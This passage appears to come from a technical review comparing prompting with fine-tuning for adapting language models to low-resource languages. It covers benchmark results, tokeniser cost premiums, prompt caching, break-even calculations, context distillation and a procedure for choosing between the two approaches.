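Across the five languages with rare scripts, DeepSeek averaged 14.8% with a plain prompt, 40.6% with a translated sentence and 36.5% after fine-tuning. In the other 15 languages, it averaged 39.2%, 50.6% and 66.9%, so the translated sentence closed 41% of the gap between the plain prompt and fine-tuning. Choosing the best prompt for each language would close more of the gap, but fine-tuning still led by an average of 13 percentage points for DeepSeek, 13 for Llama and 8 for Gemma, excluding languages that were almost absent from a model.

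Some of that lead has little to do with language. Fine-tuning on English sentences also raised English accuracy, from 82.8% to 92.6% for DeepSeek and from 64.7% to 93.1% for Gemma. The models had evidently learned this dataset's criteria for separating topics such as travel and geography, which a short prompt doesn't include.

### Why fine-tuning failed in some languages

In languages such as Santali, the models overfitted very early in training. They became better at labelling the training sentences without learning much that worked on new ones. Li and colleagues link this to two measurements. The first is information parity, which compares how predictable a model finds the same text in English and in the target language:

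information parity = −log p(English text) / −log p(same text in the target language)

The paper describes the inverse of this ratio, but its scores make sense only with the ratio as given here. DeepSeek's information parity is 0.16 for Nko and 0.36 for Urdu. The model's surprisal is therefore about six times as high for a Nko text as for its English translation, and about three times as high for an Urdu text.

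The second measurement is the token-to-byte ratio:

token-to-byte ratio = number of tokens / number of bytes

Computers store text as bytes, and a letter in a rare script often takes two or three. A tokeniser that has never seen the script may turn each byte into a separate token. The ratio is then close to 1, and the model has to recognise words from sequences of letter fragments. DeepSeek's ratio for Santali is 0.99, so a five-letter word, which takes 15 bytes, would usually become about 15 tokens.

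Fine-tuning failed where information parity was low and the token-to-byte ratio was high. A difference in just one of these measures could change the result. For example, DeepSeek splits Tigrinya, Santali and Nko almost entirely into bytes, but Tigrinya is slightly more predictable to the model than the other two, and fine-tuning helped much more with Tigrinya.

Santali shows the effect of the tokeniser. Llama and Gemma have almost the same information parity for it, 0.27 and 0.28, but Llama's tokeniser uses about 12 times as many tokens for Santali as for English, while Gemma's uses five times as many. Fine-tuning brought Llama to 27.0% and Gemma to 60.8%. The models differ in other ways too, but Gemma's result shows that fine-tuning can work for Santali. Fine-tuned Gemma also did well in Dzongkha and Tigrinya, and it beat every prompt in all three languages if the suspect Santali word lists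 are left out.

### What does a translated sentence teach the model?

Adding one well-chosen sentence and its translation to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of more than 22 points in languages where the plain prompt scored below 30%, and by under 7 points where it scored above 30%. These averages may not be exact, because the detailed results list identical scores for Llama and Gemma with this prompt in every language, so one set must be a copying error.

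The model may be learning very little of the new language, although Li and colleagues present this method as a way to teach it. If the test sentence is about football, BM25 will often find another sentence about football, and the model can get the topic from that sentence's English translation. DeepSeek's results support this explanation. It scored only 13.2% with a randomly chosen translated sentence, slightly less than with no example, even though a random sentence teaches about as much Nko as a similar one. PARC's retrieved reviews probably helped mBERT in much the same way.

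Reading comprehension is a better test, because knowing the topic of a passage is not enough to answer a question about it. Li and colleagues tested Llama on this in 11 of the languages, with four-option multiple-choice questions. The first row shows the average across all 11.

| Language | Plain prompt | Translated passages | Labelled examples | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 33.8 | 34.2 | 30.8 | 42.1 |
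| Tigrinya | 27.5 | 30.0 | 22.7 | 27.1 |
| Wolof | 26.1 | 31.9 | 25.6 | 36.1 |
| Basque | 41.5 | 42.0 | 36.7 | 62.3 |
| Urdu | 51.7 | 45.9 | 54.6 | 63.8 |

Translated passages closed only 5% of the gap on average, and fine-tuning gave the best result in nine of the languages. In Tigrinya, no method scored far from the 25% expected from guessing. The claim that prompting beats fine-tuning in barely supported languages therefore rests mainly on topic classification, where a similar sentence can reveal the answer.

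A more complex training method would probably not have changed the results much. *Which LoRA?* (2026) compared variants of LoRA for multilingual instruction tuning in Urdu, Swahili, Hindi, Bengali and Telugu, and found that the complex variants had no significant advantage over the basic version.

### Training on the language instead of the task

*Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (Toukmaji and Flanigan, 2025) seems to contradict these results, since prompting beat training in almost every comparison. The study compared five ways of adapting a model to Hausa, Luganda, Kinyarwanda, Burmese and Thai, across seven kinds of task. It used Llama 2 7B, MPT-7B and Phi-2, three models from 2023 trained mainly on English. The training took more than 4,100 GPU hours.

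None of the training used the test tasks. One method continued pretraining on text in the target language. Another did the same after giving the model a new tokeniser for that language. A third trained the model on general instructions machine-translated into the target language. The trained models then received the same prompts as the untrained ones, with as many solved examples as would fit. The fifth method translated the prompt into English and the answer back.

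Llama 2 got these scores in Hausa. The first three columns are percentages of correct answers, and the last measures overlap with reference summaries on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | School mathematics | Sentence pairs | Exam questions | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples in Hausa | 2.3 | 33.6 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Translation into English | 4.0 | 35.1 | 22.5 | 4.3 |
| Training on Hausa text | 1.2 | 32.9 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
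| New tokeniser and Hausa text | 0.8 | 18.4 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Training on Hausa instructions | 1.5 | – | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Guessing would score 33% on the sentence pairs and 25% on the exam questions, so the prompted model could hardly do these tasks either. Prompting scored higher mostly because fine-tuning made a poor model worse. In Luganda and Kinyarwanda, many of the fine-tuned models scored zero.

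To find out why, Toukmaji and Flanigan calculated what they call valid output recall, the share of answers that use one of the allowed labels, whether right or wrong:

valid output recall = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ answer i is an allowed label ]

On the African exam questions, 97% of answers followed the format of the examples with ordinary prompting, compared with 23% after training on text in the target language and 4% after training on instructions. Toukmaji and Flanigan attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities.

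The training may also have gone wrong in a more basic way. Training a model on Hausa should lower its perplexity on Hausa text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text. Perplexity fell from 84 to 12 on news articles, but on the African sentence pairs it rose from 25 to 77 after training on ordinary text and to about 153,000 after training on instructions. Numbers that large suggest unsuitable training settings or data. The study is good evidence that trying to teach an old English model a new language with few resources can ruin it, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuning for a particular task.

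Milder training on a language has also had disappointing results. Razumovskaia and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on web text in Spanish, Turkish or Marathi. On a three-point scale, people's ratings of its Spanish rose from 1.4 to 2.2 for naturalness, but only from 1.4 to 1.6 for usefulness. The model's accuracy on sentence pairs rose from 30.5% to 30.7%, still below chance.

*MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (Srivastava, Dag and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split on a much larger scale, comparing eight versions of LoRA in 146 training runs covering 200 languages. Training reliably improved the models' prediction of translation data, most of all in low-resource languages, but consistently worsened their reading comprehension. By contrast, Li and colleagues' training improved reading comprehension in most languages, presumably because it used reading questions.

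Srivastava and colleagues also found that the version that ranked first in their small trial runs was never the best at full scale. A researcher who tests a few training settings in small runs and picks one may therefore underestimate what training can do.

### Mathematics

Training on a task also has limits when all the examples are in English. In *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation*, Snegha A, Sayambhu Sen and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on English data for several tasks and tested it in other languages. They compared LoRA with prefix tuning, which uses trained vectors instead of written text. The first two columns of scores are averages for XNLI and for finding an answer in a passage. The rest are for MGSM.

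| Method | Sentence pairs | Passages | Mathematics, average | German | Swahili | Telugu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 49.9 | 65.0 | 25.3 | 26.0 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| LoRA | 74.4 | 74.1 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| Prefix tuning | 78.7 | 78.1 | 29.5 | 41.2 | 10.8 | 6.4 |

Training in English carried over well to other languages on the first two tasks. On mathematics, prefix tuning helped in German but lowered scores in Swahili and Telugu, while LoRA lowered them in nearly every language, including English. The training settings may have suited prefix tuning better than the other methods. Fine-tuning all the model's weights to find answers in passages gave a score of only 37.7, far below the score without fine-tuning, and good settings should have prevented that drop.

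On a separate reading test, the gain from English training again depended on how well the model knew the language. Prefix tuning raised the score from 50.4 to 88.1 in Russian, but only from 24.0 to 29.8 in Tigrinya. Li and colleagues had no success in Tigrinya even with training questions in that language.

The study doesn't show how much of these gains a good prompt could have achieved, because the model without fine-tuning got only a basic one. Experiments by Yong and colleagues with Qwen2.5-14B offer a closer comparison in mathematics. Putting eight solved examples in the question's language in the prompt raised the MGSM average from 70.9 to 74.1, while fine-tuning on 1,000 long English solutions raised it to 81.0, so the prompt achieved 32% of the gain from fine-tuning. This comparison is only rough, because the two methods used different solved problems and the fine-tuned model was trained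 to write much longer reasoning.

Fine-tuning can also change which language a model answers in, which accuracy alone doesn't measure. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on English reasoning. The model solved more MGSM problems but often stopped answering in the user's language, so fewer responses were both correct and in the right language. Training on translated solutions kept the language right but lowered accuracy. Reinforcement learning changed little in this experiment, while M2A, the method the paper proposes, improved both accuracy and how often the model answered in the right language. Prompts that control the thinking language involve a similar trade-off.

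Some training methods teach a model the same steps it could be prompted to follow. QAlign, one of the trained baselines in *SoT* (2025), fine-tunes a model to translate problems into English and then trains it on English solutions. QAlign is roughly the trained counterpart of self-translation, except that the model doesn't need to write out a translation for each new question.

How much a language gains from training depends on how well the model already knows it. *Align to the Pivot* (2026) trained models to make their reasoning in other languages match their reasoning in a stronger one. Swahili and Bengali, which started far below English, gained the most, and weaker models such as Mistral gained more than stronger ones. For Llama 3 and DeepSeek, the main benefit was more consistent answers across languages. But in Santali, where performance started even lower, Li and colleagues found that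 fine-tuning hardly helped two of their three models. Training therefore seems to help most when a model knows a language well enough to build on but still has room to improve.

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that the average score on MGSM has risen from 55% with PaLM-540B to above 90% with recent models, which leaves little room for improvement. When the whole gap is only a few points, one or two badly translated problems can change how much of it a prompt appears to close.

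### Translation

Prompting and fine-tuning can also work together, and a test that only compares one with the other misses this benefit. Lu and colleagues put up to 1,000 translated sentences in a prompt and found that examples still improved translation into very low-resource languages after fine-tuning.

It is less clear whether enough examples in a prompt can replace training. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* cites earlier work in which hundreds of examples matched fine-tuning on some tasks, including translation. However, *A Komi-Yazva–Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (2026) reviews several comparisons and reports that prompting alone rarely performs best across translation directions. It also describes using prompts to generate extra training examples.

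AlignX is a recent method that uses training to bring languages closer together inside a model. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignX*, start from the observation that Llama 3 represents different languages more similarly in its middle layers, then separates them again before it writes. Their training strengthens both tendencies. In the first stage, it minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

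L = L₁ + 0.3 L₂ + 0.4 L₃

L₁ is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, here on translated sentences. L₂ is large when a sentence x and its translation y have dissimilar vectors in a middle layer, compared with x and unrelated sentences:

L₂ = −log( exp(sim(x, y) / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(sim(x, yⱼ) / 0.1) )

The sum covers the correct translation and the other sentences in the same training batch. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for the correct translation and 0.6 for the only other candidate. The fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶), or about 0.88, and the penalty is 0.13. If both similarities were 0.8, the fraction would be 0.5 and the penalty 0.69. Training therefore rewards the model for distinguishing the translation from other sentences, not just for making all the vectors alike.

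L₃ trains a small classifier to judge, from the last layer, whether two sentences are in the same language. This is meant to keep the model writing in the correct language. The second stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on general instructions and translation requests, with three general examples for each translation.

The researchers trained five models in ten languages with fewer than a million translated sentence pairs. All the tests, before and after training, used a prompt with one worked example. The table shows average BLEU scores for translation among the ten languages. "Ordinary training" means the same two stages without L₂ and L₃.

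| Model | Untrained | Ordinary training | AlignX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.8 | 11.6 | 12.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 8.2 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. Bu and colleagues write that AlignX scored highest on every model, but in the ten-language version, ordinary training scored slightly higher on Mistral and LLaMA3. Extending AlignX to 51 languages raised LLaMA3's score on the original ten to 21.9. AlignX's added penalties may matter more outside translation, since AlignX improved all five models on general tests, while ordinary training made performance worse in some languages.

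LLaMA3, the strongest model, gained the least from AlignX. Its average rose by only 0.4 points, and its scores for translation into Turkish and Vietnamese each fell by more than a point. The AlignX experiments didn't include a prompt like PRETTY's, which might also have reduced the gains for LLaMA2-7B.

### Where the evidence is missing

Few studies compare prompting with fine-tuning on the same model when it has more than 30 billion parameters. The largest model Snegha A and colleagues trained has 24 billion. Evidence from the larger models in earlier sections (Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and Command R with 35 billion) is mostly about style or choice of language. Safety experiments with large models mostly compared different kinds of training.

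The table includes only comparisons on the same model, or between a base model and its tuned version. A dash marks a combination that none of these papers tested.

| Task | How well the model knows the language | Up to 8 billion parameters | 9 to 30 billion | Above 30 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic classification | Hardly at all | Prompts usually ahead with DeepSeek and Llama, fine-tuning often ahead with Gemma (Li and colleagues) | – | – |
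| Topic classification | Somewhat | Fine-tuning ahead by 8 to 13 points (Li and colleagues) | – | – |
| Reading comprehension | Hardly at all | Neither helps much in Tigrinya (Li and colleagues) | – | – |
| Reading comprehension | Somewhat | Fine-tuning ahead in nine of ten languages (Li and colleagues) | – | – |
| School mathematics | From somewhat to well | – | Fine-tuning ahead, with eight examples closing 32% of the gap (Yong and colleagues) | – |
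| Translation | From somewhat to well | About equal when the prompt supplies two good starting tokens (Zhan and colleagues) | – | – |
| General requests | Well | Fine-tuning ahead in English, Spanish, French and Basque (Ponce and Etchegoyhen) | – | English only: about equal on first answers with Llama 2, fine-tuning ahead with Llama 3 (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Answering in the right language | Well | – | – | Five examples at least as good as fine-tuning (Marchisio and colleagues) |

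## What does each approach cost, and when is each the better choice?

Fine-tuning won most of the comparisons on small models, but a developer may reasonably give up a few points of accuracy for a system that is cheaper or easier to change. Prompting adds a cost to every request. With fine-tuning, the developer pays for data and training up front, then pays part of that again whenever a new base model replaces the old one.

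How much prompting adds to the cost and delay of each request depends on the method. Worked examples and retrieved documents lengthen the input, but providers usually charge several times as much for output. Self-translation adds output and delay, since the model must finish the translation before it starts on the answer. A vote across five languages multiplies the output by about five, though the attempts can run at the same time. The trained selector that chooses between native and translated prompts needs two full answers for every request.

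### Why some languages cost more per sentence

Providers charge by the token, and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, measured the difference on 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. They define a language's premium over English as

premium = tokens in the translation / tokens in the English version

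GPT-4's tokeniser used 1.5 times as many tokens for Portuguese as for the same text in English, 3 times as many for Arabic and 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar. Most tokenisers merge the byte sequences that occur most often in their training text, so common English words become single tokens, while one Shan word for "you" takes nine.

More training text in these languages would help, but perhaps not enough. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained tokenisers on the same content in different scripts, and token counts still differed even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A tokeniser designed for a group of languages can bring the counts much closer together. The tokeniser for MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, needed only 1% more tokens for Bengali than for English, and 21% more for Telugu.

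Recent tokenisers have lower premiums on the whole, with some striking exceptions. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted tokens in professional translations of English news:

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5) | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
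| Basque | 1.61 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

For Khmer, changing the model can save more than any change to the prompt. Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also have a high premium. On programming help, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found a premium of 2.37 for Yoruba with GPT-4o's tokeniser, compared with 1.56 for Bengali. The paper suggests that Yoruba's tone marks and dotted letters break words up. The Yoruba text was machine-translated and only lightly checked, so the exact figure is uncertain.

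These ratios also affect the choice of which language a model reasons in. Reasoning that takes Qwen3 1,000 tokens in English would take about 4,560 in Hindi, and accuracy might also fall.

In 2023, ChatGPT could handle only 4,096 tokens at once, and Ahia and colleagues found that most Telugu and Amharic articles in a summarising test left no room for even one worked example. Models now accept far more text, so the problem with long inputs is mostly their price. In a simulation by Serval, each turn of a conversation adds text that takes 5,000 tokens in English and 1.41 times as many in French, and the program resends the whole history. Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price doubles above 200,000 tokens, which the French conversation passes at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. From turn 29 to turn 40, each French turn therefore costs 2.8 times as much as the English one.

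Fine-tuning removes the examples from the prompt, but the user's message and the answer stay the same length. The tokeniser is hard to change after pretraining. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, the French token premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43, and the model would still need training to use the new tokens.

Prices per token are also a poor guide to which provider is cheaper. The tokeniser of recent Claude models split the English news texts into 84,000 tokens, while most other tokenisers produced 52,000 to 54,000. Comparing the cost of whole documents accounts for this difference.

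### What prompt caching changes

Prompt caching makes long fixed prompts much cheaper. A provider can store a model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. According to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2.00 per million input tokens, or $0.10 per million if they are cached. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists the same 95% discount for Gemini 4 models.

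Storing the prompt costs extra at first. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store it for 30 minutes and $5.00 for 12 hours. If these charges replace the ordinary input price, the 30-minute cache pays for itself on the second request and the 12-hour cache on the third. A service that gets one request an hour would lose money on the 30-minute cache, because it would expire before the next request.

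Prompt caching saves more money with a fixed set of examples than with examples retrieved for each question, because retrieved examples change the prompt every time. It doesn't discount output, so translation steps and voting over several answers remain expensive.

### A break-even calculation

The number of requests at which tuning becomes cheaper is

N = cost of tuning / (cost per prompted request − cost per tuned request)

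Take a company that sorts customer messages by topic. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists charges for training and running open-weight models. For Inkling 2 Small, a million tokens cost $0.30 as input, $0.03 as cached input, $1.00 as output and $1.50 in training. Everything else in the example is an assumption:

- The tuned copy costs as much per token to run as the original.
- A message with its instruction takes 200 tokens, and the answer takes 10.
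- The prompt also contains 20 solved examples of 150 tokens each, or 3,000 tokens. The tuned model doesn't need them.
- Tuning uses 2,000 labelled messages of 200 tokens, three times each, and the company does five training runs to find good settings.
- New labels cost $0.50 each.
- Both methods are equally accurate, and staff time is free.

Training processes 2,000 × 200 × 3 × 5 = 6 million tokens and costs $9, and the labels cost $1,000. Without caching, the examples add 3,000 tokens to each request, which cost $0.0009 at $0.30 per million tokens.

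| What the tuned model replaces | Saving per request | Break-even, new labels ($1,009) | Break-even, existing labels ($9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 examples, no caching | $0.00090 | 1.1 million | 10,000 |
| 20 examples, always cached | $0.00009 | 11.2 million | 100,000 |
| A vote that adds four 500-token answers (output only) | $0.00200 | 505,000 | 4,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol with the 20 examples cached | $0.00073 | 1.4 million | 12,300 |

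The last row assumes that both tokenisers produce the same number of tokens and that the small tuned model matches the larger prompted one, which the company would have to test.

Training adds little to the cost here. Even on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the same five runs would cost $192. Labels add much more, and so would staff time. Each $500 of an engineer's time adds 5.6 million requests to the break-even point when the examples are cached. The result is also sensitive to the price of running a tuned model. Google Cloud charges the same for tuned and base models through its global service, but 1.5 times as much in specific regions. A surcharge of that size would cancel 39% of the saving calculated here with cached examples.

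In a language that needs three times as many tokens, the break-even point with new labels and caching falls from 11.2 million requests to 3.8 million, because the saving per request triples while the labels cost the same. But high token counts often go with scripts the model was barely trained on, and Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning could fail for those scripts.

### Access and replacement

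Most developers have to rely on prompting to align OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service in May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027, three months after OpenAI announced the date.

When a provider retires an open-weight model, developers can still run it elsewhere. This is the case for Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, which Thinking Machines retired from its service in June 2026. Moving to a better base model requires retraining, however, because LoRA weights fit only the model they were trained on. The labels can be reused, so in the example above, the second round of tuning would cost about $9 plus testing, far less than the first.

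A prompt moves to a new model without training, but it may not work as well there.

### What can go wrong

Pan and colleagues give forgetting as a main reason to avoid tuning, though they don't measure it. Several of the 2025 and 2026 experiments in the previous section did measure it. After tuning, Toukmaji and Flanigan's models largely stopped following the answer format, and Srivastava and colleagues' models got worse at reading comprehension. Llama 3.1 had almost no ability to solve maths problems in Telugu after Snegha A and colleagues trained it with LoRA.

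Fine-tuning doesn't always cause such damage. Krasnodębska and colleagues' refusal training left general exam scores intact. But a developer who tests only the task and language used in training can easily miss the damage. With LoRA, the developer can limit it by loading the added weights only for the requests they suit and using the original model for everything else.

Prompting doesn't change the model, but small changes to the prompt can greatly change the results. When Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek 7B one labelled Nko sentence with its English translation, moving the task description from before the example to after it raised accuracy from 30% to 42%. DeepSeek and Gemma usually did better with examples first, while Llama did slightly better with the description first. The order of the examples may matter less, as it did in Lu and colleagues' long translation prompts.

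Adding examples to a prompt can make a model less accurate. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, tested seven models on sorting news sentences by topic in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian and Czech, with and without one solved example for each of the seven topics. The examples raised Nemotron Super 3's accuracy by 10.5 points on average and lowered Llama 4 Maverick's by 8.4. With the examples, Maverick overused two of the topic labels on Ukrainian sentences.

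Ovcharov concludes that the effect of including examples in the prompt depends on the model, not the language. The task also matters. Examples improved the scores of Nemotron and Qwen3 235B on news in all four languages, but on Ukrainian legal text they lowered Nemotron's score by 12.8 points and Qwen3 235B's by 26.0. A developer who changes the model or the task therefore has to test the prompt again.

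### Training the prompt into the weights

Context distillation combines the two approaches by training a model to behave as if a prompt were present. Let c be the prompt, x a user's request and θ₀ the original weights. The method looks for

θ₁ = the θ that minimises E[ KL( p(answer | c, x; θ₀) ‖ p(answer | x; θ) ) ]

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. Only the original model is given the prompt, so the new model has to learn the prompt's effect to match the original's probabilities. In a simpler version, the original model answers many requests with the prompt, and is then fine-tuned on those requests and answers without it. For a self-translation prompt, the training data would pair each Swahili question with the answer the model reached after translating the question into English.

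This needs requests but no labels. Answering 2,000 unlabelled messages with the 20-example prompt costs about $1.94, so the total is roughly $11 instead of the $1,009 calculated above. Tuning would then pay for itself after about 12,000 requests without caching, or 122,000 with it.

The new model also learns the prompted model's mistakes. If the prompted model mislabels 20% of the messages, 20% of the training data is wrong unless the developer can filter out the errors. Filtering is possible when answers can be checked, as with maths problems. Context distillation is also a poor substitute for retrieving facts that change, such as prices or opening hours. Because it is a form of fine-tuning, it carries the same risk of forgetting and requires access to the weights or a tuning service.

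### A procedure for choosing

The order below puts the cheap measurements first. The thresholds are rough, because most of them come from small models and a few tasks.

1. **Measure the baseline.** Collect about 200 real requests in the language with correct answers, and keep them out of all prompts and training data. Score the model on them with a plain prompt, then on English versions. At 70% accuracy, a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If the score is good enough for the purpose, or the gap to English is small, there is little to gain from either method.

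2. **Count the tokens.** Run the same requests through the tokenisers of several candidate models. One sample of ordinary text is probably enough to rank them, since Ovcharov found the same ranking on Ukrainian news and encyclopaedia articles. If another model needs far fewer tokens, test that model before working on prompts or training.

3. **Check whether the model can learn from a small dataset.** If it scores close to guessing and its tokeniser produces almost one token per byte, a few hundred training examples will probably not help. Li and colleagues recommend paying people to translate a small set of sentences from the same field, then putting similar ones in the prompt. This worked for sorting sentences by topic but did little for reading comprehension, so a different model may be the only real remedy for harder tasks.

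4. **Use the data to hand.** Where the model has some ability in the language, first try English instructions and, if a good translator exists, a translated question. With a few dozen labelled examples, put them in the prompt and check that they help. With several hundred, compare fine-tuning with the best prompt on the 200 test requests. If there is no data yet, compare the price of translations with that of labels. In Li and colleagues' topic tests, labelled examples were always the best kind of prompt once the plain prompt scored above 45%, while below that, translations usually worked better.

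5. **Check access.** If the provider offers neither weights nor tuning, use the best prompt, unless a tuned open-weight model does as well on the same test.

6. **Calculate the break-even point.** If tuning is clearly more accurate, decide whether the extra accuracy is worth its price. If the two are about equal, divide the cost of tuning by the saving per request, with caching included, and compare the result with the number of requests expected before the base model needs replacing. Below that number, keep the prompt. Above it, tune on the labels, or distil the prompt if there are none. Before switching over, test the tuned model on other tasks and languages that its users rely on.
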